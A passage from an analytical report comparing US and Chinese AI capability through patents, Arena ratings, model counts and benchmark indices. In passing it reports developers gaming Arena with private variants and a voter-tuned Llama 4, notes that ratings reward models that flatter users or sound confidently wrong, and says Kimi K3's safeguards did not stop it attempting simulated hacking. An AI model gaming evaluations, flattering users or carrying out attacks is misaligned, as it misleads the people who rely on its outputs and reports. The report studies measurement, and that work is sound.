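Another mistake is to treat the patents granted in one year as all the patents a country holds. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*, a newsletter article, says China "holds" 97,990 AI patents, and Voronoi wrote that China had "accumulated" 70% of the world's. Both figures cover a single year. Fang and colleagues found that the US and Chinese patent offices granted almost the same number from 2010 to 2023, 659,504 in the United States and 651,629 in China, and the American figure is probably too low.

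### Is China's lead inflated?

Sceptics argue that Chinese organisations file many patents to collect subsidies or meet official targets, but the subsidy explanation has become harder to defend. The Chinese government evidently saw a problem too, because in January 2021 its patent office told local governments to stop subsidising patent applications by the end of that June and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. If subsidies had been driving most of the filings, applications should have fallen, but in 2024 they rose by 9%. Local governments may have ignored the order, and other rewards remain, such as a tax break for certified high-tech companies, which need intellectual property to qualify.

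Chinese applicants also file little abroad. According to WIPO's *Patents and utility models*, they filed about 1.8 million applications in 2024, of which about 1.67 million were in China and around 7% were abroad. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank, puts the international share of China's generative AI applications at under 10%. Filing abroad means paying for translators and foreign lawyers, so it suggests the owner expects the invention to earn money there. But a company that sells only in China has little reason to file elsewhere, however good its invention. State Grid, the fourth-largest holder of Chinese AI patents, has a mainly domestic business, running most of China's electricity network.

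MUFG adds that these inventions have passed only China's review. That may not matter much, because earlier research cited by Fang and colleagues found the two countries' examination standards broadly comparable.

The sceptics' best evidence is forward citations, the citations that a patent receives from later patents. American patents received 52% of all forward citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents received 30%. Stanford HAI compares the 52% with the American share of patents, 12%, but that share is for 2024 alone. The United States had 43% of new AI patents in 2015, and those older patents have had more time to receive citations.

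It is fairer to compare patents the same number of years after publication. After ten years, about 19% of American AI patents have no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. Different citation habits may explain part of this gap. American law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier work they know about, which produces long citation lists, and patents, like papers, tend to cite work from their own country. But habits would have to differ greatly to explain a gap of 25 percentage points, so I think the average American AI patent is probably more influential.

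Citations are less helpful for working out which country learns from the other, because two studies of them could lead readers to opposite conclusions. Stanford HAI reports that American patents often cite Chinese ones, while Chinese patents cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues conclude that China relies more on American technology than the reverse. They count citations to patents on any subject and adjust for how many patents each country has available to cite, while Stanford HAI compares unadjusted flows of citations to AI patents.

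### The evidence from stock prices

Fang and colleagues argue that if Chinese AI patents were only a way to get subsidies, investors would take little notice of them. To test this, they used a method from earlier research on American stocks. When a listed company receives a patent, they compare its share price with the market over the next few days and convert the difference into money:

value of a patent ≈ (company's return − market's return) × company's market value ÷ patents it received that day

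Suppose a company worth $100 billion receives ten patents, and its shares then outperform the market by 0.02 percentage points. That is a gain of $20 million, or $2 million per patent. Share prices move far more than this for other reasons, so this way of valuing patents needs a statistical correction for noise and is informative only as an average over many patents.

In both countries, AI patents were worth more on average than other patents in all seven fields of AI they studied. This counts against the idea that Chinese companies' AI patents are worthless, but it leaves several other explanations open:

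1. A patent that brings in a subsidy or a tax break is worth money to shareholders. Investors could value subsidy-driven patents quite rationally.
2. The method multiplies by the company's size. The same 0.01% rise is worth $100 million to a trillion-dollar company and $100,000 to a billion-dollar one. If large companies own more of the AI patents, these will look more valuable even when investors react no more strongly to them.
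3. The comparison is between AI patents and other patents in the same country. If subsidies had lowered the quality of all Chinese patents, those on AI could still come out ahead.

The method also can't value patents from organisations without shares, such as universities. According to SCCEI's brief, the premium extends to patents held by China's universities and state-owned enterprises. But Fang and colleagues measured the premium only for listed companies. Some of those are state-owned, but the published comparison doesn't separate them.

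The state-sector measure uses citations instead. Each of the three types of patent owner gets a score equal to its share of the citations made by private companies divided by its share of all patents. The scores are then scaled to add up to one. If private companies had no preference, each type would score 0.333.

| Owner of the cited AI patent | Score |
|---|---|
| Private companies | 0.467 |
| State-owned companies | 0.321 |
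| Universities and research institutes | 0.212 |

Private companies cite the state sector less than its share of patents would predict. Patent for patent, they cite state-owned companies about 69% as often as they cite other private companies, and universities about 45% as often. Fang and colleagues mistakenly conclude that private companies are more likely to build on the state sector's inventions than on one another's, because the last two scores add up to 0.533. With no preference, those scores would add up to 0.667.

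These rates are still much too high for patents that are mostly junk, so the data support a weaker version of the reply. Patent examiners also add some citations, so a citation doesn't prove that the company learned anything from the earlier patent.

### What a patent lead shows

Patents are reasonable evidence of how widely a country's organisations are developing uses for AI. State Grid's high rank suggests that AI work in China reaches well beyond technology companies. The work is also spreading geographically, with the share of Chinese AI patents from outside the ten cities that led early on rising from about 13% to 26%. Stanford HAI notes that Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in energy and wind power, which is what we'd expect if patents follow a country's existing industries.

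Patents are poor evidence of who has the best models. American patents in natural language processing peaked at 7,930 in 2020 and then declined, though missing records may account for part of the drop. Chinese patents in the field rose sharply. Yet during those years OpenAI released ChatGPT and American labs took the lead in language models.

Kangxin's *WIPO Report Shows GenAI Patent Applications Tripled in Two Years* (2026) reads too much into patents. The Chinese intellectual property firm noted that six of the top ten applicants for generative AI patents are based in China, and took this as a sign of China's growing "dominance" in the sector. Kangxin doesn't mention frontier models, but most readers would assume that a country dominating generative AI has the best ones. CAISI's evaluation three months earlier had suggested that China did not.

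MUFG made a similar mistake in the other direction when it argued that Chinese innovations have little room to grow commercially abroad because Chinese applicants rarely file for patents there. A foreign patent helps a company stop others from copying its invention, but the company doesn't need one to sell abroad. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, and its lack of foreign patents hasn't stopped people from using them.

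## Leaderboard scores and counts of models

Papers and patents are indirect evidence of how good a country's AI models are. Testing the models is more direct. Companies, universities and hobbyists do this constantly and publish the results in rankings called leaderboards.

Most leaderboards score models either by the share of a benchmark's questions they answer correctly or by human votes. Among the benchmarks, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, MATH has competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks. The best-known source of votes is Arena, a website that researchers from Berkeley launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later turned into a company. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models by 22 November 2026 (Arena,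 2026).

### How votes become ratings

Arena could rank models by how often they win, but a model would then benefit from meeting weak opponents. Instead it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that chess and Go federations also use, according to *AutoEval Done Right* (2024). The method gives each AI model a single number for its strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two models' numbers. Arena reports the results on a scale like that of Elo ratings in chess. If one model's rating is d points above another's, then:

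expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating difference (d) | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 39 | 56% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Arena's formula for expected win rates uses only the difference between two models' ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would leave all the expected win rates the same. A rating of zero therefore doesn't mean zero ability, and a model rated 1,500 isn't 50% better than one rated 1,000.

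A single score also hides differences between kinds of task. If one model writes better code and another writes better poems, which one ranks higher depends on how many visitors ask for code.

### The 2.7% lead

The 2.7% American lead that Stanford HAI reported comes from these ratings. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The percentage appears to be the 39-point difference divided by the lower rating, since 39 ÷ 1,464 is 2.66% and 39 ÷ 1,503 is 2.59%. Stanford HAI didn't always use the same divisor. It gave a 49-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3% in one place, which matches dividing by the higher rating, and 3.4% in another, which matches dividing by the lower.

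Dividing by either rating is a mistake because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, where 20° isn't twice as warm as 10°. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the ratings would be 503 and 464, and the American lead would be 8.4%. If it added 1,000 points, the lead would be 1.6%. Neither change would affect the votes.

The 39-point gap means that voters should prefer the American model in about 56% of contests. This slight preference doesn't show that the models are almost equally capable. Arena presents its text ranking as an answer to the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and many everyday requests are easy enough for both models to answer well. Suppose that voters choose roughly at random on 88% of requests, and that the American model wins every contest on the other 12%, which are hard. Its overall win rate would be 0.88 × 50% + 12%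 = 56%. A model that was slightly better at everything could have the same win rate. The rating doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the difference would matter a lot to someone who needs help with hard problems.

Arena's later ratings suggest that the leaderboard misses some progress on hard tasks. In November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 still had 1,503 points, one more than Claude Fable 5.2, which was by then Anthropic's strongest public model. Anyone relying on Arena alone would conclude that Anthropic had barely improved its models since March.

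The ratings support the claim that Chinese models caught up a great deal in 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the American lead was 9.26% in January 2024, which was a little over 100 points at the ratings of the time, or a win rate of about 65%. The 2026 edition shows that the lead had fallen to 5 points by February 2025 but was 39 points in March 2026, so it grew in the year before Stanford HAI described the gap as effectively closed.

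Even the February 2025 figure depends on the edition. The 2025 report gave the gap as 23 points, with a Google model first, while the 2026 report gave it as 5 points, with an OpenAI model first. The figures differ probably because the later edition used ratings that Arena had corrected for answer style. If so, a change of method narrowed the gap by 18 points, nearly half the lead people quoted in 2026.

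The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%, down from 17.5-31.6 percentage points". The older figures are differences in the share of test questions solved, so they can't be compared directly with the 2.7%, which is a percentage of an Arena rating. The article also called the gap "2.7% and shrinking", although it had grown since February 2025.

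### Tests that have become too easy

The numbers 17.5 and 31.6 come from the 2025 edition of the AI Index, in which Stanford HAI compared the best American and Chinese scores on four tests:

| Test | US lead, end of 2023 | US lead, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |
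| MMMU (expert questions with images) | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |

On the first three tests, the American lead shrank by between 88% and 98% in one year. This is partly because a test stops separating strong models once they get nearly everything right. Suppose one model solves 98% of the problems in a test and another solves 96.4%. The gap is only 1.6 points, but the second model makes 80% more mistakes. However much the first model improves, its score can rise by at most two points.

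MMMU was further from its ceiling. The best model scored 78.2% at the end of 2024, below the human benchmark of 82.6%, and the American lead on this test shrank by only 40%. We'd expect this if ceilings had narrowed the gaps on the other tests, but Chinese developers may instead have been weaker at interpreting images, which MMMU requires.

The convergence was real, since a weak model can't score close to the ceiling. By the end of 2024 the best Chinese models could do most of what the three easier tests measure. But the scores can't show how far the best American models had gone beyond that.

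Small gaps near a benchmark's maximum score are also statistically unreliable. On HumanEval, a gap of 3.7 points is six programming tasks. Stanford HAI cites a review of 24 prominent benchmarks, 14 of which did not report statistical significance, so readers often can't tell whether a difference of this size is more than chance.

Faulty questions can lower the ceiling further, because a model that gives the right answer loses marks if the answer key is wrong. But Stanford HAI probably misread a figure when it reported error rates of up to 42% on widely used benchmarks, with the highest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the underlying research, software flagged suspicious questions for experts to check. Stanford HAI's chart labels the results "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If it means that here,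 the experts confirmed about 21 bad questions in a test of more than 1,000.

### Leaked questions and favourable conditions

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which often includes test questions and their answers. This problem, called contamination, makes a model look more capable than it is. A model that can solve 60% of a test's questions and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them will score about 68%. Stanford HAI cites a study by the data company Scale that found significant contamination on GSM8K in many language models.

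Testers guard against contamination mainly by replacing the questions regularly, as the makers of LiveBench do, or by keeping them private, as CAISI does for some of its tests. A test with private questions is called a held-out benchmark. Contamination can distort national comparisons because there is no particular reason to expect it to raise everyone's scores equally.

Developers also choose how to run a test and which results to publish. When Google launched Gemini Ultra, it reported an MMLU score obtained by prompting the model to reason step by step, which other developers had not done. Reiter (2025) describes a similar case with OpenAI's o1 model and SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. When Alejandro Cuadron ran the test himself, o1 scored much lower than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had used a different setup. Reiter thinks OpenAI could perhaps justify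 this, but it made comparisons with other models on the leaderboard meaningless.

Stanford HAI gathers many of its scores from companies' papers and blog posts, and it wrote in 2025 that it assumes companies report them accurately. Even if they do, a gap of one or two points between an American and a Chinese model could come from differences in how the two companies ran the test.

### Private testing on Arena

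Arena's voters write their own requests, so a developer can't train a model on a fixed list of answers. But a developer can enter many unreleased versions of a model, look at their ratings, and publish only the best one. Every rating contains some luck, so the highest of several is likely to be one that got lucky. In symbols, if N versions receive estimated ratings r₁ to r_N, the expected value of the highest is greater than the expected value of a typical one:

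E[max(r₁, …, r_N)] > E[r₁]

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies commonly tested private versions of their models on Arena. The study used data on two million Arena contests and identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4 launched, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs.

To see how much luck affects ratings, researchers entered two identical copies of a small model in the leaderboard under different names. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which were rated 1,059 and 1,097. That 38-point gap is about as large as the American lead over China in March 2026.

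LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. The company, now called Arena, pointed out that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was noise. By its own analysis, testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points to the best one's rating after 3,000 votes, and the effect would disappear as new votes came in. It added that any developer could test versions privately under a policy that had been public since March 2024.

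LMArena also rejected a simulation in which Singh and colleagues found much larger gains. It was right to be sceptical, because the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the versions' ratings vary, and Singh and colleagues chose that number. They also reported the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

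A rough calculation gives an estimate in between. The identical copies had margins of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 20 points too high. LMArena's estimate is lower partly because more votes make each rating more precise. Neither number is large by chess standards, but 20 points is half the gap between the United States and China.

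The two sides also disagree about what counts as inflation. If the versions a developer tests really differ, the winner's lead isn't only luck, and much of it will remain when new people vote. LMArena argues that this is good because the developer has found its best model. But the developer has found the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the best at anything else.

Singh and colleagues tested this worry by training models on conversations from Arena. As they raised the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks hardly improved. LMArena replied that the result doesn't apply to Arena because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues had noted that scores on the two are very closely correlated, but a correlation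 among ordinary models might not hold for one trained specifically for the test. The experiment shows that a model can get much better at Arena-style questions without improving much elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much the model's score on Arena itself would rise.

If private testing and access to Arena's data inflate ratings, they probably inflated the American lead in early 2025. Meta, Google and Amazon tested the most private versions. Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of all the data from Arena's contests, compared with about 30% for 83 open-weight models combined. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

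Both sides have an interest in the argument. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The founders' own paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), lists Google and Microsoft among the project's supporters. When it became a company, LMArena promised that its leaderboard would never favour any developer. It also accepted part of the criticism, saying that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the published rating as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

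### What voters like

Developers know that presentation can sway voters. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena's leaderboard that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena also added the publicly downloadable version and tightened its rules. Meta disputed wider accusations that it had gamed benchmarks.

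Arena had already begun to correct for style. In 2024 its organisers, then called LMSYS, added each answer's length and its number of headings, bold phrases and list items to the statistical model. This separates a preference for long or neatly formatted answers from a preference for their content. LMSYS (2024) reported that, with this correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard requests and Meta's earlier Llama 3.1 rose to third.

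The correction works only for features that someone has thought to count. It doesn't remove the advantage of a model that flatters the user or sounds confident when it is wrong. Voters may also miss errors in answers to questions they couldn't have answered themselves.

### Counts of notable models

Some analysts count the important models each country produces instead of comparing scores. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, and later raised the totals to 59 and 35 on its web page. The ratio stayed at about 1.7 to one.

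According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out the rules for the hand-compiled database behind these counts, a model is notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark, or similar evidence
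- comparable historical importance
- a judgment by Epoch AI's staff that the model is equally notable

Some of these criteria depend on the other proxies, since citations and high benchmark scores help a model qualify. The criteria have also changed. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual, set the citation threshold at 1,000.

Stanford HAI assigns models to countries based on the author affiliations in the paper introducing each model. It uses whole counting, so one author at an American institution is enough for a model to count as American.

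The database may also have missed Chinese models. When Epoch AI studied how much compute Chinese developers were using, it dropped the notability requirement because models from China had historically been less likely to count as notable. Stanford HAI warned in the 2025 edition that the selection could overlook countries that get less coverage. News coverage is one of the ways Epoch AI finds new models, and less prominent ones can take months to appear in the database.

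These later additions make it risky to compare one year's report with the next. In the 2025 report, Stanford HAI counted 61 notable models for 2024, including 40 from the United States and 15 from China. A year later, the total for 2024 had grown to 98. The Next Web compared China's original count of 15 with its count of 30 for 2025 and reported that the number had doubled. But the 2026 report, which used updated data for both years, found fewer new models in 2025 than in 2024 in every major region, including China. China's updated count for 2024 must therefore have been above 30.

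A page from Fudan University in Shanghai contains a different mistake with the same figures. It listed 61 American models against 15 Chinese ones in 2023, 40 against 15 in 2024, and the 2.7% gap in 2026 as if they were three points on one trend. The first two compare how many models each country made, while the third compares the best model from each.

Model counts don't show who has the best model. OpenAI had more than twice as many notable models as Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic led Arena in March 2026. A company can raise its count by releasing several versions a year instead of one. The count is a better guide to how much serious development is happening in a country. For that purpose, a ratio of 1.7 to one is informative, though it probably understates China's development slightly.

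### The case for testing the product

Benchmark scores have one great advantage over papers, patents and chips because they come from running a model. A country can't score highly on a hard, uncontaminated test without a good model.

Scores also appear much sooner than citations and patent grants, which lag by years. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and by February its Arena rating was close to that of the best American model.

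Outsiders can also often check scores by running tests themselves, but they can't check in this way whether a patent total predicts good models. Cuadron found the problem with o1's result by rerunning the test, and Singh and colleagues measured the noise on Arena by entering the same model twice.

Gaming leaderboards also has limits. Despite its 27 private versions, Meta's best rating in March 2026 was only 1,335, the lowest of the eight developers that Stanford HAI compared. Meta returned to the top five by November with a new model, Muse Wonder.

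A conclusion is safer when different kinds of score support it. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 models held the first three places on Arena. Epoch AI's *Models* page, which ranks models by their combined results on many benchmarks, had OpenAI first and Anthropic second. However, the newest model in its top ten dated from early September, and Gemini 4 may have been missing. The two rankings put different companies first, but the top ten models in both were all American.

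## Turning score gaps into months of lead

If one country's best model solves 79% of a test's puzzles and another country's solves 46%, it isn't obvious whether the second country is slightly behind or far behind. Analysts often convert the gap into time. They combine results from many tests into one score for each model, then look up when the leading country's models first reached the score that the other country's best model has now.

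### From many tests to one score

Simply averaging percentages would be unfair to a model that had taken mostly hard tests. Item response theory, a statistical method from exam research, avoids this by estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, and assumes that:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

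Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. If ability is 2.2 higher than difficulty, the chance is 90%, and if it is 2.2 lower, the chance is 10%.

Software estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by searching for the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks for its trend.

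CAISI reports abilities on a scale like Arena's, where each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. If DeepSeek has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance.

Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. A steep slope means a small difference in ability produces a large difference in scores. On the ECI's own scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, so an ECI point is not comparable to a CAISI point.

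Like an Arena rating, both scores hide differences between kinds of task. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score somewhere in between.

### Looking back and looking forward

Suppose the leader has 100 points and gains two a month, while the follower has 90 and gains one a month. The leader had 90 points five months ago, so the backward-looking gap is five months. The follower will need ten months to reach 100, so the forward-looking gap is ten months. If both sides progress steadily:

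backward-looking gap = score gap ÷ leader's gain per month

forward-looking gap = score gap ÷ follower's gain per month

Most published figures are backward-looking because they need only past release dates, while a forward-looking gap is a forecast. The same wait can count as either. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, which DeepSeek's R1 matched on several tests on 20 January 2025. That 4.3-month wait was the forward-looking gap in September, when nobody could yet measure it, and the backward-looking gap in January.

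Scores jump when new models are released, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. Under the nearest-model method, an analyst counts the months from the release of one of these two to the release of the follower's model. Choosing the weaker one gives a longer gap because it came out earlier. Alternatively, the analyst can fit a trend line to each country's scores and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. This makes the result less dependent on individual releases, but it also smooths over real breaks in the trend.

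The nearest-model gap also depends on when it is measured. It grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then drops. A figure published on the day of a big Chinese release therefore shows the gap at its smallest.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. But on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

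CAISI published results for nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
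| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Most of the lag comes from three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges; PortBench, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language; and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by at least 33 percentage points on each of these and by no more than seven on any other test. It beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests.

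CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, so it counts for a fifth of the total, while each mathematics test counts for a fifteenth. Averaging the percentages in the table with different weights gives an estimate of their effect. This is cruder than CAISI's method, which uses results on individual tasks.

| Weighting | GPT-5.5's average lead over DeepSeek | Opus 4.6's average lead over DeepSeek |
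|---|---|---|
| Five domains equally | 20 points | 8 points |
| Nine benchmarks equally | 14 points | 5 points |
| Without cyber and abstract reasoning | 9 points | 2 points |
| Science and mathematics only | 4 points | −2 points |

In the last row, DeepSeek is slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, which came out 11 weeks earlier. Science and mathematics scores alone would therefore put the lag at under three months, close to what DeepSeek's own benchmarks implied. But all three models score at least 92% on every mathematics test, so their similar scores are weak evidence that they are equally good at mathematics.

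Earlier results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, showed the same pattern. When CAISI (2025) tested it, the model scored 89.3% on a test of general knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5, but 40.0% on a set of hacking challenges, against 73.5% for GPT-5.

The statistical uncertainty in CAISI's scores is small and matters much less than the choice of tests. Each score has a margin of error of about 28 points. If the American frontier went from roughly 800 to 1,260 in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, it gained about 54 points a month, so the combined margin of two scores equals about three weeks of progress.

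### Objections to CAISI's result

One objection to private tests such as PortBench, which CAISI built and hasn't published, is that outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair or the scoring is sound. But if CAISI published the tasks, they could end up in models' training data.

Another problem is that the tester, CAISI, belongs to a government that wants to win the AI race. The announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates".

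CAISI took several precautions. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones where DeepSeek did well. It ran DeepSeek with the developer's recommended settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, to rule out a faulty installation.

Reproducing a public score shows that CAISI ran the model properly, but not that PortBench is a good test. Committing to tests in advance prevents CAISI from choosing them after seeing the results, but not from choosing areas where it already expects a Chinese model to be weak. CAISI had found in 2025 that DeepSeek lagged most in software engineering and cyber tasks. It still has good reason to test these areas, since a security agency ought to care about hacking.

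Some evidence counts against the idea that CAISI is simply biased toward American models. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

*How far behind are open models*, a study from outside government, found a similar difference between public and private tests. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 comparisons, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Restricting the analysis to Chinese models gave much the same result for recent years. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which can degrade their performance. CAISI ran DeepSeek on its own rented chips,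 so this explanation doesn't apply to CAISI's result.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model quickly ranked third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, in a statement quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

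Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American testing institutes, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
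| Complete attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

The last row comes from ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks.

K3's ten attempts varied a lot. They averaged 17 steps, but one reached step 32 and the other nine averaged about 15. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what they will do for an ordinary customer. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

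These results can't tell us how far behind K3 is in general, any more than its rank on one index can. A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, tried to put a number on the overall gap and got very different answers from different methods:

| Index | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Nearest models | About 1.5 months |
| Artificial Analysis | Fitted trends | 2.9 months |
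| ECI | Nearest models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| ECI | Fitted trends | 6.1 months |
| ECI | Forward-looking | 11 months |

The two indices differ partly in how they weight tests. Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand, and according to scaling01, 58% of the total weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths. ECI estimates each test's difficulty from models' results, so a model gains more from solving what others can't. K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model seven months older.

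The ECI figures need checking because K3's score of 155.5 is the analyst's own calculation and uses some results that Moonshot reported itself. Epoch AI's published scores from May 2026 support the conversion into months. They place 155.5 between Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) and GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), both released on 5 February. That gives a gap of 5.3 months, at the upper end of the analyst's range.

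But the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the choice of comparison model. The analyst gives K3's score a 90% confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's list, the American frontier reached the bottom of that interval in December 2025 and the top in April 2026. The gap could therefore be from about three to seven months, even if the index measures ability perfectly.

The 11-month figure instead measures the time from the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026 until the Chinese trend line reaches its estimated score. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161. The trend line reaches 161 in March 2027, with a 90% band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Less than eight of the 11 months remained when K3 appeared.

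Independent writers reached estimates similar to the ECI ones. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He also noted that all its benchmark scores came from runs at maximum effort, which typically generated far more text per task than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol does.

### The record since 2023

For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available and found the last date when the best American model had scored no higher, treating scores within one ECI point as equal. The gap was the time since that date. It averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

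K3's gap was about five months on the day of its release, while Epoch AI's average of seven months includes the long waits between Chinese releases. A release-day gap should instead be compared with the gap's earlier low points, and K3's was not below the previous minimum. It is therefore not a sign that China had broken its earlier pattern.

Small differences in definition can also change the average gap. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, were on average four months behind American models between January and May 2026. It treated an open model as having caught up with an older American one unless the American one was clearly better, after allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score higher, the average gap is six months.

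The autumn 2026 estimates mostly fall between four and nine months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind on a version of ECI that covers only cybersecurity. In November, Dan Wang estimated the American labs' overall lead at six to nine months. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the gap doubled during the autumn.

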